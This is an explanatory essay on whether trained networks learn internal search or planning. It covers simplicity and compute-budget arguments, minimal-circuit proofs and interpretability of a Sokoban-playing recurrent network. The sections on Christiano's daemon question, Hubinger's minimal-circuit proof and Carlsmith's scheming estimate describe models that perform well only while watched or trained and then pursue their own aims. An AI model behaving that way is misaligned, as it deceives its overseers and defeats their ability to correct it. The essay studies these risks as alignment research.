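Vendrov accepted the argument from smaller problems only for recurrent networks, which apply the same parameters repeatedly. Such a network can use one procedure on a problem and then on its parts. A transformer, the design behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed series of different layers, so it might need a separate copy of the procedure for each level of the problem. This exception is narrower than it was in 2022, because language models that reason in writing run the same network again for every token.

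Vendrov and Wentworth disagreed partly about what "search" means. For Vendrov, a search evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best. For Wentworth, a general search takes in any problem from a broad class and returns a plan, however it finds one. Vendrov objected that this could include Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations by direct calculation, without comparing candidates. Wentworth's argument therefore supports general problem-solving better than it supports long comparisons of alternatives, and a very efficient general search might compare only a few plans.

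Vendrov still rejected the compression argument for the networks of the time, arguing that gradient descent does not search for short programs.

### Whether gradient descent prefers short programs

Wentworth's case that selection favours internal search rests on how many parameter settings produce each program. If a program needs only some of a network's parameters to have particular values, the others can vary freely, so many settings give the same behaviour and training is more likely to find one. If each constrained parameter must lie within a particular tenth of its range, a program that constrains 20 parameters occupies ten billion times as much of the space of settings as one that constrains 30.

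Vendrov asked why, in that case, developers could not shrink GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. Vendrov estimated that they could roughly halve such models before performance dropped sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that having half the directions free would already be a great deal of freedom. The free directions also need not be single parameters that someone could delete. Changing two parameters together might leave the behaviour intact even though the network needs both. In *From SLT to AIT* (2025), Bushnaq later derived an upper bound on the errors of neural networks under idealised Bayesian learning and connected it to the theory of program length. Bayesian learning weighs all parameter settings by how well they fit the data, so the bound doesn't directly describe gradient descent.

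There is good evidence that networks favour simple functions. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) set the parameters of small networks at random 100 million times and recorded which function of seven binary inputs each network computed. The probability of a function fell exponentially as its complexity rose. They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. Networks with a weaker bias towards simplicity made more mistakes when the function they had to learn was simple.

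Mingard and colleagues measured complexity by how poorly the list of 128 outputs compressed, not by the length of the program that produced it. These two measures can differ greatly for search. The program that plays the hashing game well is short, but its moves look random, so a list of them would hardly compress. The bias they found could therefore work against such a program.

Experiments that vary the number of training tasks come closer to testing the effect of N. They study in-context learning, in which a network works out a task from examples in its input without changing its parameters. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) reports that a small transformer switched sharply from memorising tasks to generalising as the training tasks became more diverse. This fits the prediction that variety favours general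 methods, but Nguyen and Reddy attribute the switch to how fast different parts of the network learn, not to a lack of room for memorised answers.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) instead explains the switch as a trade-off between fitting the data and keeping the solution simple. With many tasks, the memorising solution becomes so complex that the network's bias towards simplicity strongly disfavours it. This bias weakened as the researchers widened parts of the network, which suggests that large networks may be under less pressure to compress. In both sets of experiments, the alternative to memorising was a general method, which need not involve search.

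Vendrov mainly objected that training selects for a small L2 norm, not for a short program. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, and developers commonly use weight decay to keep it small. When Bushnaq suggested that the two preferences might be roughly equivalent, Vendrov replied that this would be a crux, meaning that a proof could change Vendrov's mind.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a close relation for looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers as many times as they need. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function, and let δ be the smallest nonzero size that a weight can have. For very complex functions, the network with the smallest norm satisfies

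(sum of squared weights) / δ² ≈ K / log₂ K

If the shortest program is a million bits long, the right-hand side is about 50,000. When every nonzero weight has size δ, that is also the number of nonzero weights.

The proof converts networks into programs and back. A network with a small norm has few nonzero weights, so a short program can list their positions and values and then simulate the network. To convert a program into a network, Musat stores its text in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights and adds a small circuit that reads and runs it. The smallest-norm network can therefore be one that runs a short search program, no matter how long the search takes.

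This answers part of Vendrov's objection, because among looped networks that compute the same function, a preference for small weights is close to a preference for short programs. But the theorem describes the best possible network and does not show that gradient descent finds it. It also places no limit on running time, while a program tuned for one machine has a deadline. The theorem gives little support to Wentworth's argument about the number of parameter settings, because when Musat considered very wide looped networks with random weights, either almost none had a small norm or almost none ever produced an output.

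A different kind of simplicity seems to matter for networks that cannot loop. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studied residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. In these networks, a small weighted sum of the parameters' sizes corresponds to a small circuit, meaning one with few logical operations. Minimising that sum guarantees only that the circuit's size is at most about the square of the smallest possible size. A circuit has no loops, so it needs new components each time a program would repeat a step.

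Jacot notes that the smallest circuit is a poor substitute for the shortest program when the running time is much longer than the program itself, as it often is in search. If the 2,000-bit path-finder needs 1,000 rounds of 100 operations to solve the maze with 5,000 turns, its circuit has 100,000 components. If storing a turn takes one component, the list of turns needs only 5,000, so it is the smaller circuit even though the path-finder is the shorter program.

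## The case that a fixed compute budget selects against search

A short search program can replace a long list of answers, but it has to repeat the search every time it acts. Vendrov argues in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* that, on a fixed machine, a program that uses operations to compare candidates has fewer left for anything else, including a better direct rule. Vendrov doubts that gradient descent favours short programs strongly enough, if at all, to make up for this.

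### What else the budget could pay for

Vendrov traces the expectation of search to how people write software. A programmer usually looks for the shortest program that solves a problem exactly, because the programmer's time costs far more than the computer's. With no limit on running time, that program is often a search with a simple objective. The extreme case is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. Vendrov suggests that bogosort may be the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items.

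Gradient descent works within a fixed compute budget. Vendrov imagines a network with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training looks for the settings that give the best approximate answer within those limits. Suppose such a network compared ten candidate plans. Evaluating them one after another would leave five steps for each, while evaluating them side by side would give each all 50 steps but only a tenth of the operations and memory. A rule that goes straight to one answer can use the whole budget on it. The handicap for search would be less than tenfold, since the candidates could share some work, such as reading the input.

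Whether ten rough evaluations are better than one careful answer depends on the task. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) tested a related trade-off by training small language models on Sudoku and CountDown. In CountDown, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. One model learned from records of a depth-first search, which follows a line of attempts until it fails and then backs up. The other learned only from correct solutions. At test time, this second model produced several independent answers, and a puzzle counted as solved if any of them was right. With equal computation, the model trained only on solutions did better at CountDown, and the model trained on search records did better at Sudoku.

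The CountDown result is weaker evidence against search than it looks. Producing many answers and keeping a correct one is itself a simple search, done outside the network. The backtracking model had also learned to imitate one particular search, including its inefficiencies. When Qin and colleagues removed an intermediate step from the records, so that the backtracking model had to do that step internally, it performed about as well as the direct model. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers instead of imitation, consistently improved the backtracking model but had mixed effects on the direct model.

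### Where Vendrov would still expect search

Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as solving a maze that changes every time. No shortcut works reliably in such a maze, so a program loses little or nothing by searching. A preference for simple programs could then be enough to select one that searches.

A network still has to be able to learn the search. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained transformers to find connections in graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. With the right training examples, the transformers learned to store the set of points that each point can reach and to merge these sets from layer to layer. They had more difficulty with larger graphs, and making the models bigger did not help.

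Merging also lets search use less computation than the example with ten plans suggests. A network that has computed what lies within four steps of every point can combine those results to find what lies within eight. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer in which each layer beyond the second doubles how far ahead it can check before a move. Eight more layers multiply that range by 256. A limit on the number of layers therefore limits how far ahead this search can check, but that range can still be large.

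As another exception, Vendrov accepts that pressure to find compact programs could favour search. Evolution faces this pressure because it selects DNA, which has to describe a brain indirectly and in far less space than a list of its connections would take. Hubinger and colleagues call this constraint an information funnel and note that deep learning lacks one, because gradient descent sets every weight directly. Vendrov thinks future training methods might introduce one, for example if many computers train a network together over slow connections.

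Vendrov's argument also allows for programs that pursue goals without searching. A thermostat compares the current temperature with a target and acts on the difference, without considering alternatives. A network could contain many such controllers, arranged in levels, and represent the outcomes it steers towards. Vendrov suspects search is more brittle than control at the same level of ability, but thinks either could be lethal in a sufficiently capable system. Evidence against internal search would therefore remove only part of a designer's worry.

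Vendrov cited AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II, as a strong program that probably does not compare many possibilities. AlphaZero examines tens of thousands of positions before it moves. Vendrov was less sure about AlphaZero's policy network on its own. It proposes moves without the hand-written search, but it learned by imitating that search's results. Another participant in the discussion, who defined search more broadly, was certain that the policy network does search.

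### Whether the smallest circuit can contain an agent

In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed a more precise version of the problem in a post called *Open question*. He asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of logic gates) that solves a problem could be a "daemon", meaning an agent that solves the problem only because doing so serves its own aims. Such an agent might predict well while good predictions keep it in use, then use its predictions for other ends when conditions change.

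Christiano suspected that the answer was no. Suppose the agent first considers whether to predict well, concludes that it should, and then makes its prediction. A circuit that makes the prediction directly can't decide against predicting well, and it needs fewer gates, so the agent's circuit wasn't the smallest.

If Christiano is right, the smallest circuit would not include an agent's deliberation about its aims, but it could still search for a solution to the problem. A route-finder, for example, has no hidden aims to deliberate about but may still need to compare routes.

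Hubinger and colleagues go further and conjecture that the circuit with the fewest gates for a task, or with the shortest delay between input and output, is never a mesa-optimizer. If the base optimizer is penalized for computation at run time, it has a reason to do the optimization in advance and give the program ready-made heuristics. They describe the conjecture as speculative, and another passage in their paper suggests a difficult case for it. People often choose by comparing plans, and predicting what they will do may require a similar process, so the smallest circuit that predicts them well may also have to search.

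There is no obvious way to prove Christiano's version. The natural method would be to take any circuit containing a daemon and show how to build a smaller one. However, the daemon's computation may be scrambled together with the useful part, in the extreme case by cryptography, so that no efficient procedure can separate them. A proof would then have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving a practical way to find it. Concepts such as "daemon" also lack exact definitions. Christiano did not think the question mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly prefer simple programs. He did expect work on it to produce useful ideas.

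### Hubinger's reduction

Evan Hubinger answered in 2019 with *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, which considers tasks that require learning. One task might supply labelled photographs of animals and another labelled pictures of crops, and in each the program has to classify a new image. Hubinger argues that the fastest way to handle every such task may be to train a model on the supplied examples and run it on the new image. A program that did this would be searching, because training is a search over possible models.

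The post is about deceptive behaviour, in which a program performs well during training but fails harmfully elsewhere. The proof has five steps:

1. Take a set of tasks and a required average score, and let M be the smallest circuit that reaches it. Assume that M searches for a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and then runs it.
2. Assume that on at least one task, T, the policy that M finds is deceptive.
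3. Combine the tasks into a single environment. Each run begins in one of the original tasks, chosen at random, and stays there. The actions and rewards are unchanged.
4. A circuit reaches the required score in this environment exactly when it reaches the required average over the original tasks. M is therefore also the smallest circuit for the combined environment.
5. When a run begins in T, M finds and runs the deceptive policy. The smallest circuit for a single environment can therefore behave deceptively.

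The proof depends on the base optimizer selecting M for its small size, while M only needs to find policies that score well. The policy that M can find most quickly need not be the smallest or the fastest to run, so Christiano's shortcut may not apply to it. Penalising computation in the outer program therefore guarantees nothing about the policies that program finds.

John Wentworth pointed out in the comments that the proof never uses the assumption that M searches. "Deceptive" could stand for any property. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has the property on one of them, then so does the smallest circuit for some single task. The converse is trivial, because a set can contain just one task. Wentworth concluded that the two open problems are equivalent.

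Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but replied that search gives a plausible reason to believe the proof's assumptions. The argument that the smallest circuits perform search therefore depends on its first step, which the proof does not establish.

### Stored answers against search at run time

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted the first step. People use machine learning to recognise images because they cannot write a good classifier directly. If they could, it would run faster than a program that has to learn first. By the same reasoning, the smallest or fastest program would contain the result of the search instead of the search itself. If there were only a handful of tasks, the program could check which one it faced and run the policy for that task.

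A footnote in Hubinger's post already addresses this reply. A table of answers probably does better at first, but it grows with the number of problems, while a learning algorithm takes about the same time for each. For example, if a stored answer takes 20 gates, including those that recognise its situation, and a search that handles every situation takes 10,000, the search is smaller once there are more than 500 situations.

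| Kinds of situation | Gates for stored answers | Gates for search | Smaller circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 10,000 | Stored answers |
| 500 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Equal |
| 2,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | Search |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 | Search |

On a machine with 50,000 gates, both programs fit when there are 2,000 kinds of situation, but only the search fits when there are 10,000. A machine with 5,000 gates has no room for the search. It can store 250 answers, and for everything else it needs heuristics that each cover many situations. Vendrov's argument is strongest for such a machine.

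Selecting for small size and selecting for speed can favor different programs. A circuit needs gates for every stored answer, whether or not it uses that answer. An ordinary computer can find an entry in a sorted table of 10,000 with about 14 comparisons, so a table can remain faster than a search program even after it has grown much larger than that program. Hubinger made this distinction in reply to Shah, saying that a giant table would not be the smallest circuit but might do better if programs were selected purely for speed. A standard feedforward network is closer to the circuit, because it multiplies by all its weights on every input.

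Hubinger argued that a lookup table can be slower than search. The example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. There are infinitely many such functions, and Hubinger would be surprised if the fastest method were not something like gradient descent. Even for a large finite set, looking up the right function could take a lot of computation. Suppose the lowest point is at one of 1,024 positions, and the program can check only whether the curve rises from one position to the next. Each check in the middle of the remaining positions eliminates half of them, so ten checks find the lowest point. A lookup table would also need at least ten such checks in the worst case, because the checks must distinguish 1,024 possible answers.

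Shah accepted that a table would not work for infinitely many inputs, but still expected the fastest program to combine very good heuristics that solve the problem directly. This is clearly right for some families of functions. If every function has the form ax² + bx + c, with a positive, the program can calculate the lowest point as −b/(2a) without comparing any positions. Increasing the number of inputs can therefore rule out a table without making search the best alternative. Search is the best alternative only if the inputs share no direct method, or if that method takes more compute than searching.

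In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), small transformers learned to fit straight-line relationships in context. With more than about 2,900 training tasks, they switched from memorising those tasks to generalising, and learned much as they would have with an unlimited supply. Their predictions approached those of ridge regression, which has a direct formula, so the result is some evidence for Shah's expectation over Hubinger's.

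*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) gives a reason for such a threshold in classifiers trained with weight decay. As the number of examples grows, a network needs larger weights to memorise them all, while the weights needed for the general method stay about the same size. At some critical number of examples the two methods are equally efficient, as they are at 500 situations in the table. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a related pattern over the course of training, where errors on new tasks eventually rise if there are few training tasks but keep falling if there are many.

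Longer training can bring the stored answers back. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports that, at medium levels of diversity, networks first learned the general method and later returned to memorising, which fits the training tasks better. The time before they returned grew faster than the number of tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesises that above some level of diversity a network never returns, but the earlier experiments found a slow drift towards memorising even when diversity was high. The outcome can therefore depend on when the designer stops training, as well as on the number of situations and the size of the network.

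### Caps and penalties

Vendrov considers a base optimizer with a fixed amount of computation to allocate, while Hubinger and colleagues consider one that pays for each unit it uses. A *cap* forbids computation above a limit and leaves the rest free. A *penalty* charges for every unit. If a program scores V and uses c units, the base optimizer solves one of two problems:

Cap: maximise V, with c no larger than C

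Penalty: maximise V − λc

where C is the limit and λ is the price per unit. Four invented programs show how much this matters:

| Program | Units used | Score | Score with a penalty of 0.001 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few rules | 10 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| A few rules and a search | 60 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Many rules | 60 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Many rules and a search | 110 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

With a cap of 100 units, the best program has many rules and no search. This is the case Vendrov describes, in which a search would improve on a few rules, but adding more rules improves on them further for the same computation. With a cap of 200, the last program wins because everything fits under the cap and using the spare units carries no penalty. With the penalty, the best program has only a few rules, however high the cap is. Adding a search raises the score by 0.01 and takes 50 units, so it is worthwhile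 only when the penalty is below 0.0002 per unit.

A fixed network trained by gradient descent can do only a limited amount of computation per input, but it gains nothing by finishing early, because every input passes through every layer. Weight decay penalizes the size of the weights that encode a search, but not the time the search takes. Penalizing running time directly is hard. *The speed simplicity prior is probably anti deceptive* noted in 2022 that researchers didn't know how to vary the size of the running network in a way that gradient descent could adjust.

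Ordinary training of a fixed network therefore does not create the pressure that Hubinger and colleagues describe in their conjecture. Vendrov's argument applies to such training, but only when the network is short of capacity. If the direct rules have stopped improving and some layers are still free, a search can use those layers without displacing anything.

A small search might also displace too little other computation for training to select against it. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith estimates how much computation would go to the deliberation that Christiano expected the smallest circuit to skip. In a feedforward network with 1,000 layers and just under 10,000 sequential steps, ten steps of reasoning about whether to perform well in training would use about 0.1% of the computation. Carlsmith notes that training would have to optimize very hard to be sensitive to such a difference,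 and that other factors, such as how early training stops, could easily outweigh it. Comparing thousands of plans one by one would take far more than ten steps, so the estimate shows only that a fixed network has room for a brief search.

Designers can penalise computation more easily in language models that reason in writing, because the length of the reasoning varies. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) contrasts cutting off answers at a maximum length with rewards that fall as answers get longer. Some methods combine the two. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a larger penalty per token when the user requests less effort. The total penalty has a maximum, after which further tokens add nothing to it.

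Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) compare a cap with a penalty fairly directly in *AALC*. They trained language models on mathematics problems with a limit of about 1,000 tokens per answer. In some runs the reward depended only on correctness, and in others it also included a length penalty that took effect as accuracy approached a target. On the MATH benchmark, one model averaged 557 tokens with the correctness reward and 271 with the penalty, with accuracy of about 83% in both cases. Training under the cap alone put little pressure on the model to drop the extra 286 tokens.

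The penalty also made several search-like steps rarer, including backtracking, listing possibilities, setting subgoals and checking results. But the models still needed some of their reasoning. Li and colleagues found that accuracy on each benchmark fell sharply below a certain length. A penalty ten times as strong reduced another model's accuracy from 73% to 71%.

A fall in the number of such steps does not show that the penalty selects against search in particular. In *Leash* (2025), which used a penalty that adapts during training, the average answer to competition mathematics problems shrank by 63%, from 16,900 tokens to 6,200. The number of expressions such as "recheck" and "re-evaluate" fell by 61%, from 9.38 to 3.62, so the model rechecked about as often per token as before.

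## Planning found inside a recurrent network that plays Sokoban

The experiment closest to the case in dispute uses Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse. Researchers trained a network with no built-in planner to play it, using a fixed number of rounds of computation per move, then looked inside the network for signs of search.

A level is a grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. In these experiments the open area is at most eight squares by eight. The player moves one square at a time, pushes a box by walking into it, and completes the level by getting every box onto a target.

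The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck there. Unless the corner is a target, the player can no longer finish the level. Other mistakes are harder to foresee. For example, pushing a box onto a target at the mouth of a corridor can cut the player off from another box at the far end. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

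### Three rounds of computation per move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the network in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), where they asked whether an ordinary network could learn to plan from reward alone. "Model-free" means that the network has no built-in model of the game for trying out moves. It gains 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and loses a small amount for every move. Training strengthens whatever behavior leads to more points.

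The network's design is called DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. Its memory is a grid with one cell for each square of the board. A layer updates every cell from the picture of the board and the previous contents of that cell and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. DRC(3,3), the version that most later work studies, has three layers and runs them three times per move, so nine layer updates happen in sequence before a final part of the network picks the move. The memory carries over between moves, so an unfinished computation can continue at the next move.

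After a billion training moves, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels. A network built to simulate future moves solved 84%, and one modelled on a standard planning algorithm solved 56%. Guez and colleagues also trained on only 10,000 levels, to see whether the network would memorise them. The success rate of DRC(3,3) was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move, the gap was 33.5 points. DRC(1,1) does a third of the computation and has about 300,000 fewer parameters, and either difference could explain why it memorised more.

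They then held the player still for up to ten moves at the start of a level while the network kept running on the same picture. These *thinking steps* raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not arranged in a grid, did not improve.

The way the medium levels were selected probably enlarges this effect. They are newly generated levels that a DRC(1,1) failed ten times in a row. This network's memory was blank at the start of every move, so it could not spread a computation over several moves. More computation is most likely to help on levels that defeat such a network. The hard levels are those that a DRC(3,3) failed ten times.

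Guez and colleagues used the network's behaviour to judge whether it was planning, and deliberately made no claim about what happened inside it. A large collection of heuristics might produce much the same behaviour as planning.

### Reading a plan from the network's memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked inside a DRC(3,3) they had trained on 250 million moves. They counted its computation as planning only if the network formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

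They guessed that it would store a plan square by square, and looked for two concepts:

- *Agent approach direction*: whether the player will step onto this square later in the level and, if so, from which direction the next time.
- *Box push direction*: whether the player will push a box off this square later and, if so, which way the next one will go.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on what the network does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after a level had ended.

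The researchers looked for the concepts using *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a concept from a network's internal activity. The simplest probe took the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square and computed a weighted sum for each of the five values. It had 160 parameters, which gave it little capacity to work out a route by itself. A larger probe also read the eight neighbouring squares. As a baseline, they trained the same kinds of probe on the picture of the board instead of the network's memory.

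Most squares have the value "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. The researchers therefore scored each of the five values separately and averaged the scores. By this measure, the probes that read the network's memory did far better than the baseline at all three layers. Adding the neighbouring squares hardly improved their scores, which suggests that the network stores its plan for each square in that square's cell.

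### How the plans form

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. During the first few rounds of a level, several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until they met. This resembles bidirectional search, which programmers use because two short searches that meet in the middle usually examine fewer positions than one long search.

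Some routes also changed in ways that suggest the network was evaluating them. In one level, the first route took a box down into a corridor and then sideways to a target. This route was short but impossible, because the box would block the player from reaching the side where the player had to push. A few rounds later, the arrows showed a longer route that worked. In other levels, the routes of two boxes led to the same target, and then one route switched to a free target.

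The researchers also altered levels during play. In five examples, they added a wall across a planned route, and each time the network formed a new route around it. In five others, they removed a wall to open a shortcut, but the network changed its plan in only three. Because they picked these examples by hand, the results show that the network can revise a plan but not how often it does.

### Changing the plan changes the behaviour

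A probe can find information that a network stores but does not use. To test whether the network used its stored plan, Bush and colleagues changed the plan and watched what the player did. A trained probe has a list of 32 weights for each value of a concept. Adding the list for "left" to the network's activity at a square pushes the network towards representing "left" there.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which one box had a short and a long route to its target. Without intervention, the network chose the short option. The researchers then wrote "never" along the short option and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the network solved the level by the long option. For comparison, they repeated the test with random lists of similar size.

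| Layer changed | Player's path | Player's path, random | Box's route | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely among the random lists, but the trained lists did clearly better on average at every layer. Similar changes could also help the network. In another 200 levels, the obvious first push blocked a corridor, and the network solved none without thinking steps. Writing the right direction at one or two squares let it solve levels it otherwise failed.

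A harder test gave a different result for the player's path. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another DRC(3,3) for two billion moves and changed its stored directions at thousands of positions from the hard levels. Changing a box's stored direction had the intended effect 49% of the time. The figure was 83% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without an obvious deadlock. For the player's direction, the figures were only 7% and 21%.

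The tests differ in ways that could explain much of this. Bush and colleagues used simple levels and blocked the whole short path at every move, while the later test changed the plan only at the current square. Both results fit a network that mainly plans where the boxes should go and then works out how the player should get there.

### When planning appeared in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million moves for the first 50 million and trained new probes on each copy. Copies whose plans the probes could read more accurately also gained more from five extra thinking steps on 1,000 medium levels. Both trends could reflect the network's general improvement at the game, although a better player doesn't necessarily gain more from extra time.

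Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the benefit of thinking steps over a longer training period. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million moves, and it grew slightly until about 200 million. It then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. They suggest that the network was learning better heuristics for when to stop and think on medium levels. If so, continued training under a fixed budget made extra computation less useful on those levels but did not remove the planning.

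### What extra thinking time is worth

By the end of training, this network solved about 77% of medium levels. Giving it six thinking steps, or 18 extra rounds, raised its success rate by 4.7%. The rate fell slightly with more than 16 steps. Taufeeque and colleagues plotted the gain from eight steps on hard levels throughout training but did not state its size.

The performance profile of this network therefore rises, levels off and then dips. Unlike the profiles in Russell and Subramanian's theory, it can fall, because a DRC keeps revising a single plan without storing its best finished answer, and a later version can be worse. On one level from another collection, the network succeeded with up to 16 thinking steps and failed with 32 or more.

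Extra time helps mainly by preventing hasty pushes. On levels that the network failed without thinking steps but solved with six, its failed attempts put the first box on a target about four moves too early. Bush and colleagues measured the same weakness using corridors of different lengths, where the obvious first push shut the player out. Their network solved at least half of the levels with no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, but needed two steps to do so for corridors of ten squares and three for corridors of fourteen. A search that spreads along the corridor would produce this pattern, while heuristics that merely work better after a short delay would not obviously do so.

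The network also gained time without help. It sometimes walked in a circle and returned to the same square without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, most of them beginning in the first five moves. They found several signs that the cycles serve to extend the computation:

- On hard levels, the plan was less accurate at the start of a cycle than at the same point in other levels, and it improved about 60% faster per move during the cycle.
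- Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles.
- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the player's next 30 moves or more were unchanged in at least 60% of levels.
- When they trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, the networks stood still more often, and the total time spent on cycles and standing still hardly changed.

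The network loses 0.1 points for each wasted move and earns 10 for finishing a level. Pausing for one move is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than one percentage point, leaving aside the other rewards and the lower weight that training gives to later ones. The designers fixed the computation at three rounds per move, but the network could compute for longer by taking more moves, up to 360 rounds within the limit of 120 moves per level.

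### Why the gains do not track A*

Taufeeque and colleagues compared the network with A*, the guided version of Dijkstra's algorithm, on the same levels. A* used the distance from each box to its nearest target to estimate the work remaining, and they counted the positions it expanded before finding the best solution. If the network searched in a similar way, it should have needed more thinking steps on levels that took A* more work, but the relationship was weak at best.

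However, levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. This makes sense if the network extends many routes at once. A* expands positions one by one, so its work grows with the number of promising alternatives. A parallel search can follow those alternatives at the same time, so its running time depends more on the length of the longest route it has to follow. The comparison is therefore evidence against a search like A* with that particular estimate, but not against search in general.

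At the time, the researchers concluded with low confidence that the network did not search, which they defined as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. Their evidence was the A* result and the fact that they had looked for stored values of competing plans and found none. They could very accurately predict the network's overall estimate of its future reward from its activity, but probably because the activity reveals how many squares the player will cross.

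### The mechanism in the weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) provided a different kind of evidence in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by tracing the computation through the network's weights. Each of the three layers stores 32 numbers per square, giving 96 maps of the board, called *channels*. The researchers inspected every channel by hand and found that 59 carry the plan. In a channel for pushing right, for example, high activity on a square means a box on that square will go right.

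One experiment checked these labels by erasing what the channels carried over from the previous round of computation. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the success rate by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing the same number of path channels, 37 chosen at random, lowered it by 41.3%.

The network builds a route as follows:

1. Weights that detect boxes, targets and the player activate the path channels on nearby squares.
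2. Other weights, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, copy this activity to the next square in the same direction. They work forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker weights start turns, so a route tends to run straight until something stops it.
3. Walls and targets add negative activity, which keeps routes from running through or past them.
4. When a route hits a wall, the negative activity spreads back along it and weakens it. Another route can then grow from an earlier junction.
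5. When two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The fourth step is a form of backtracking. In one test, the researchers made the negative activity at a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. When they repeated this with cases from 512 levels, the change stopped the plan from retreating in 85% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 49% in the channels for imminent moves. To test the competition in the fifth step, they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active.

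This competition appeared early in training, after about 19 million of the two billion moves. The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting points and found path channels and plan extension kernels in all of them. Bush and colleagues had described their own network similarly, although the two teams share a member, Adrià Garriga-Alonso.

The mechanism also explains why the network failed on long routes even with more computation. In 2024, the team replaced the final part of the network with probes that read off the next move, which allowed it to play on boards larger than those it had trained on. It solved zig-zag mazes up to 15 squares wide but failed at 16, however many thinking steps it had. In the follow-up, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activity fades as a route gets longer. On a 40-by-40 board, the plan stopped growing after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying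 the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag mazes up to 25 squares wide.

Training had therefore matched the strength of these weights to small boards. A designer who tested the network only with extra time would have concluded that it could not solve the larger mazes, even though a single multiplication of the weights let it solve many of them.

### Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer

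The follow-up reverses the earlier conclusion and describes the network as a mesa-optimizer, on the grounds that the network has a planning process and something like a learned value for each route. The evidence for internal search is strong, because the network holds competing routes at the same time and selects between them before it moves. Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires the program to represent its objective explicitly, and the evidence for that is weaker.

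Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer route, even though every extra move lowers the score, because that route reached the target with stronger activity. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one still two, the network chose the short route.

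The network normally takes short routes because, as it grows routes, it finishes the short ones first. The researchers found no measure of length in the network. Its activity can reasonably be said to rank the routes, as a value would, but nobody has shown that it stores a goal separately from the process that draws the routes.

The account also does not explain how the network switches between boxes partway through a plan, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes which plan the network selects. The researchers found no clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels.

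### How far the game and the design favour planning

The network learned to search without being instructed to, even though it had a fixed number of rounds per move. Its search improved when the researchers gave it more rounds per move than it had in training. A designer therefore cannot safely assume that a network with a limit on computation per decision will learn a set of heuristics. It is less clear how far this result extends to other tasks, because both the game and the network suit planning unusually well.

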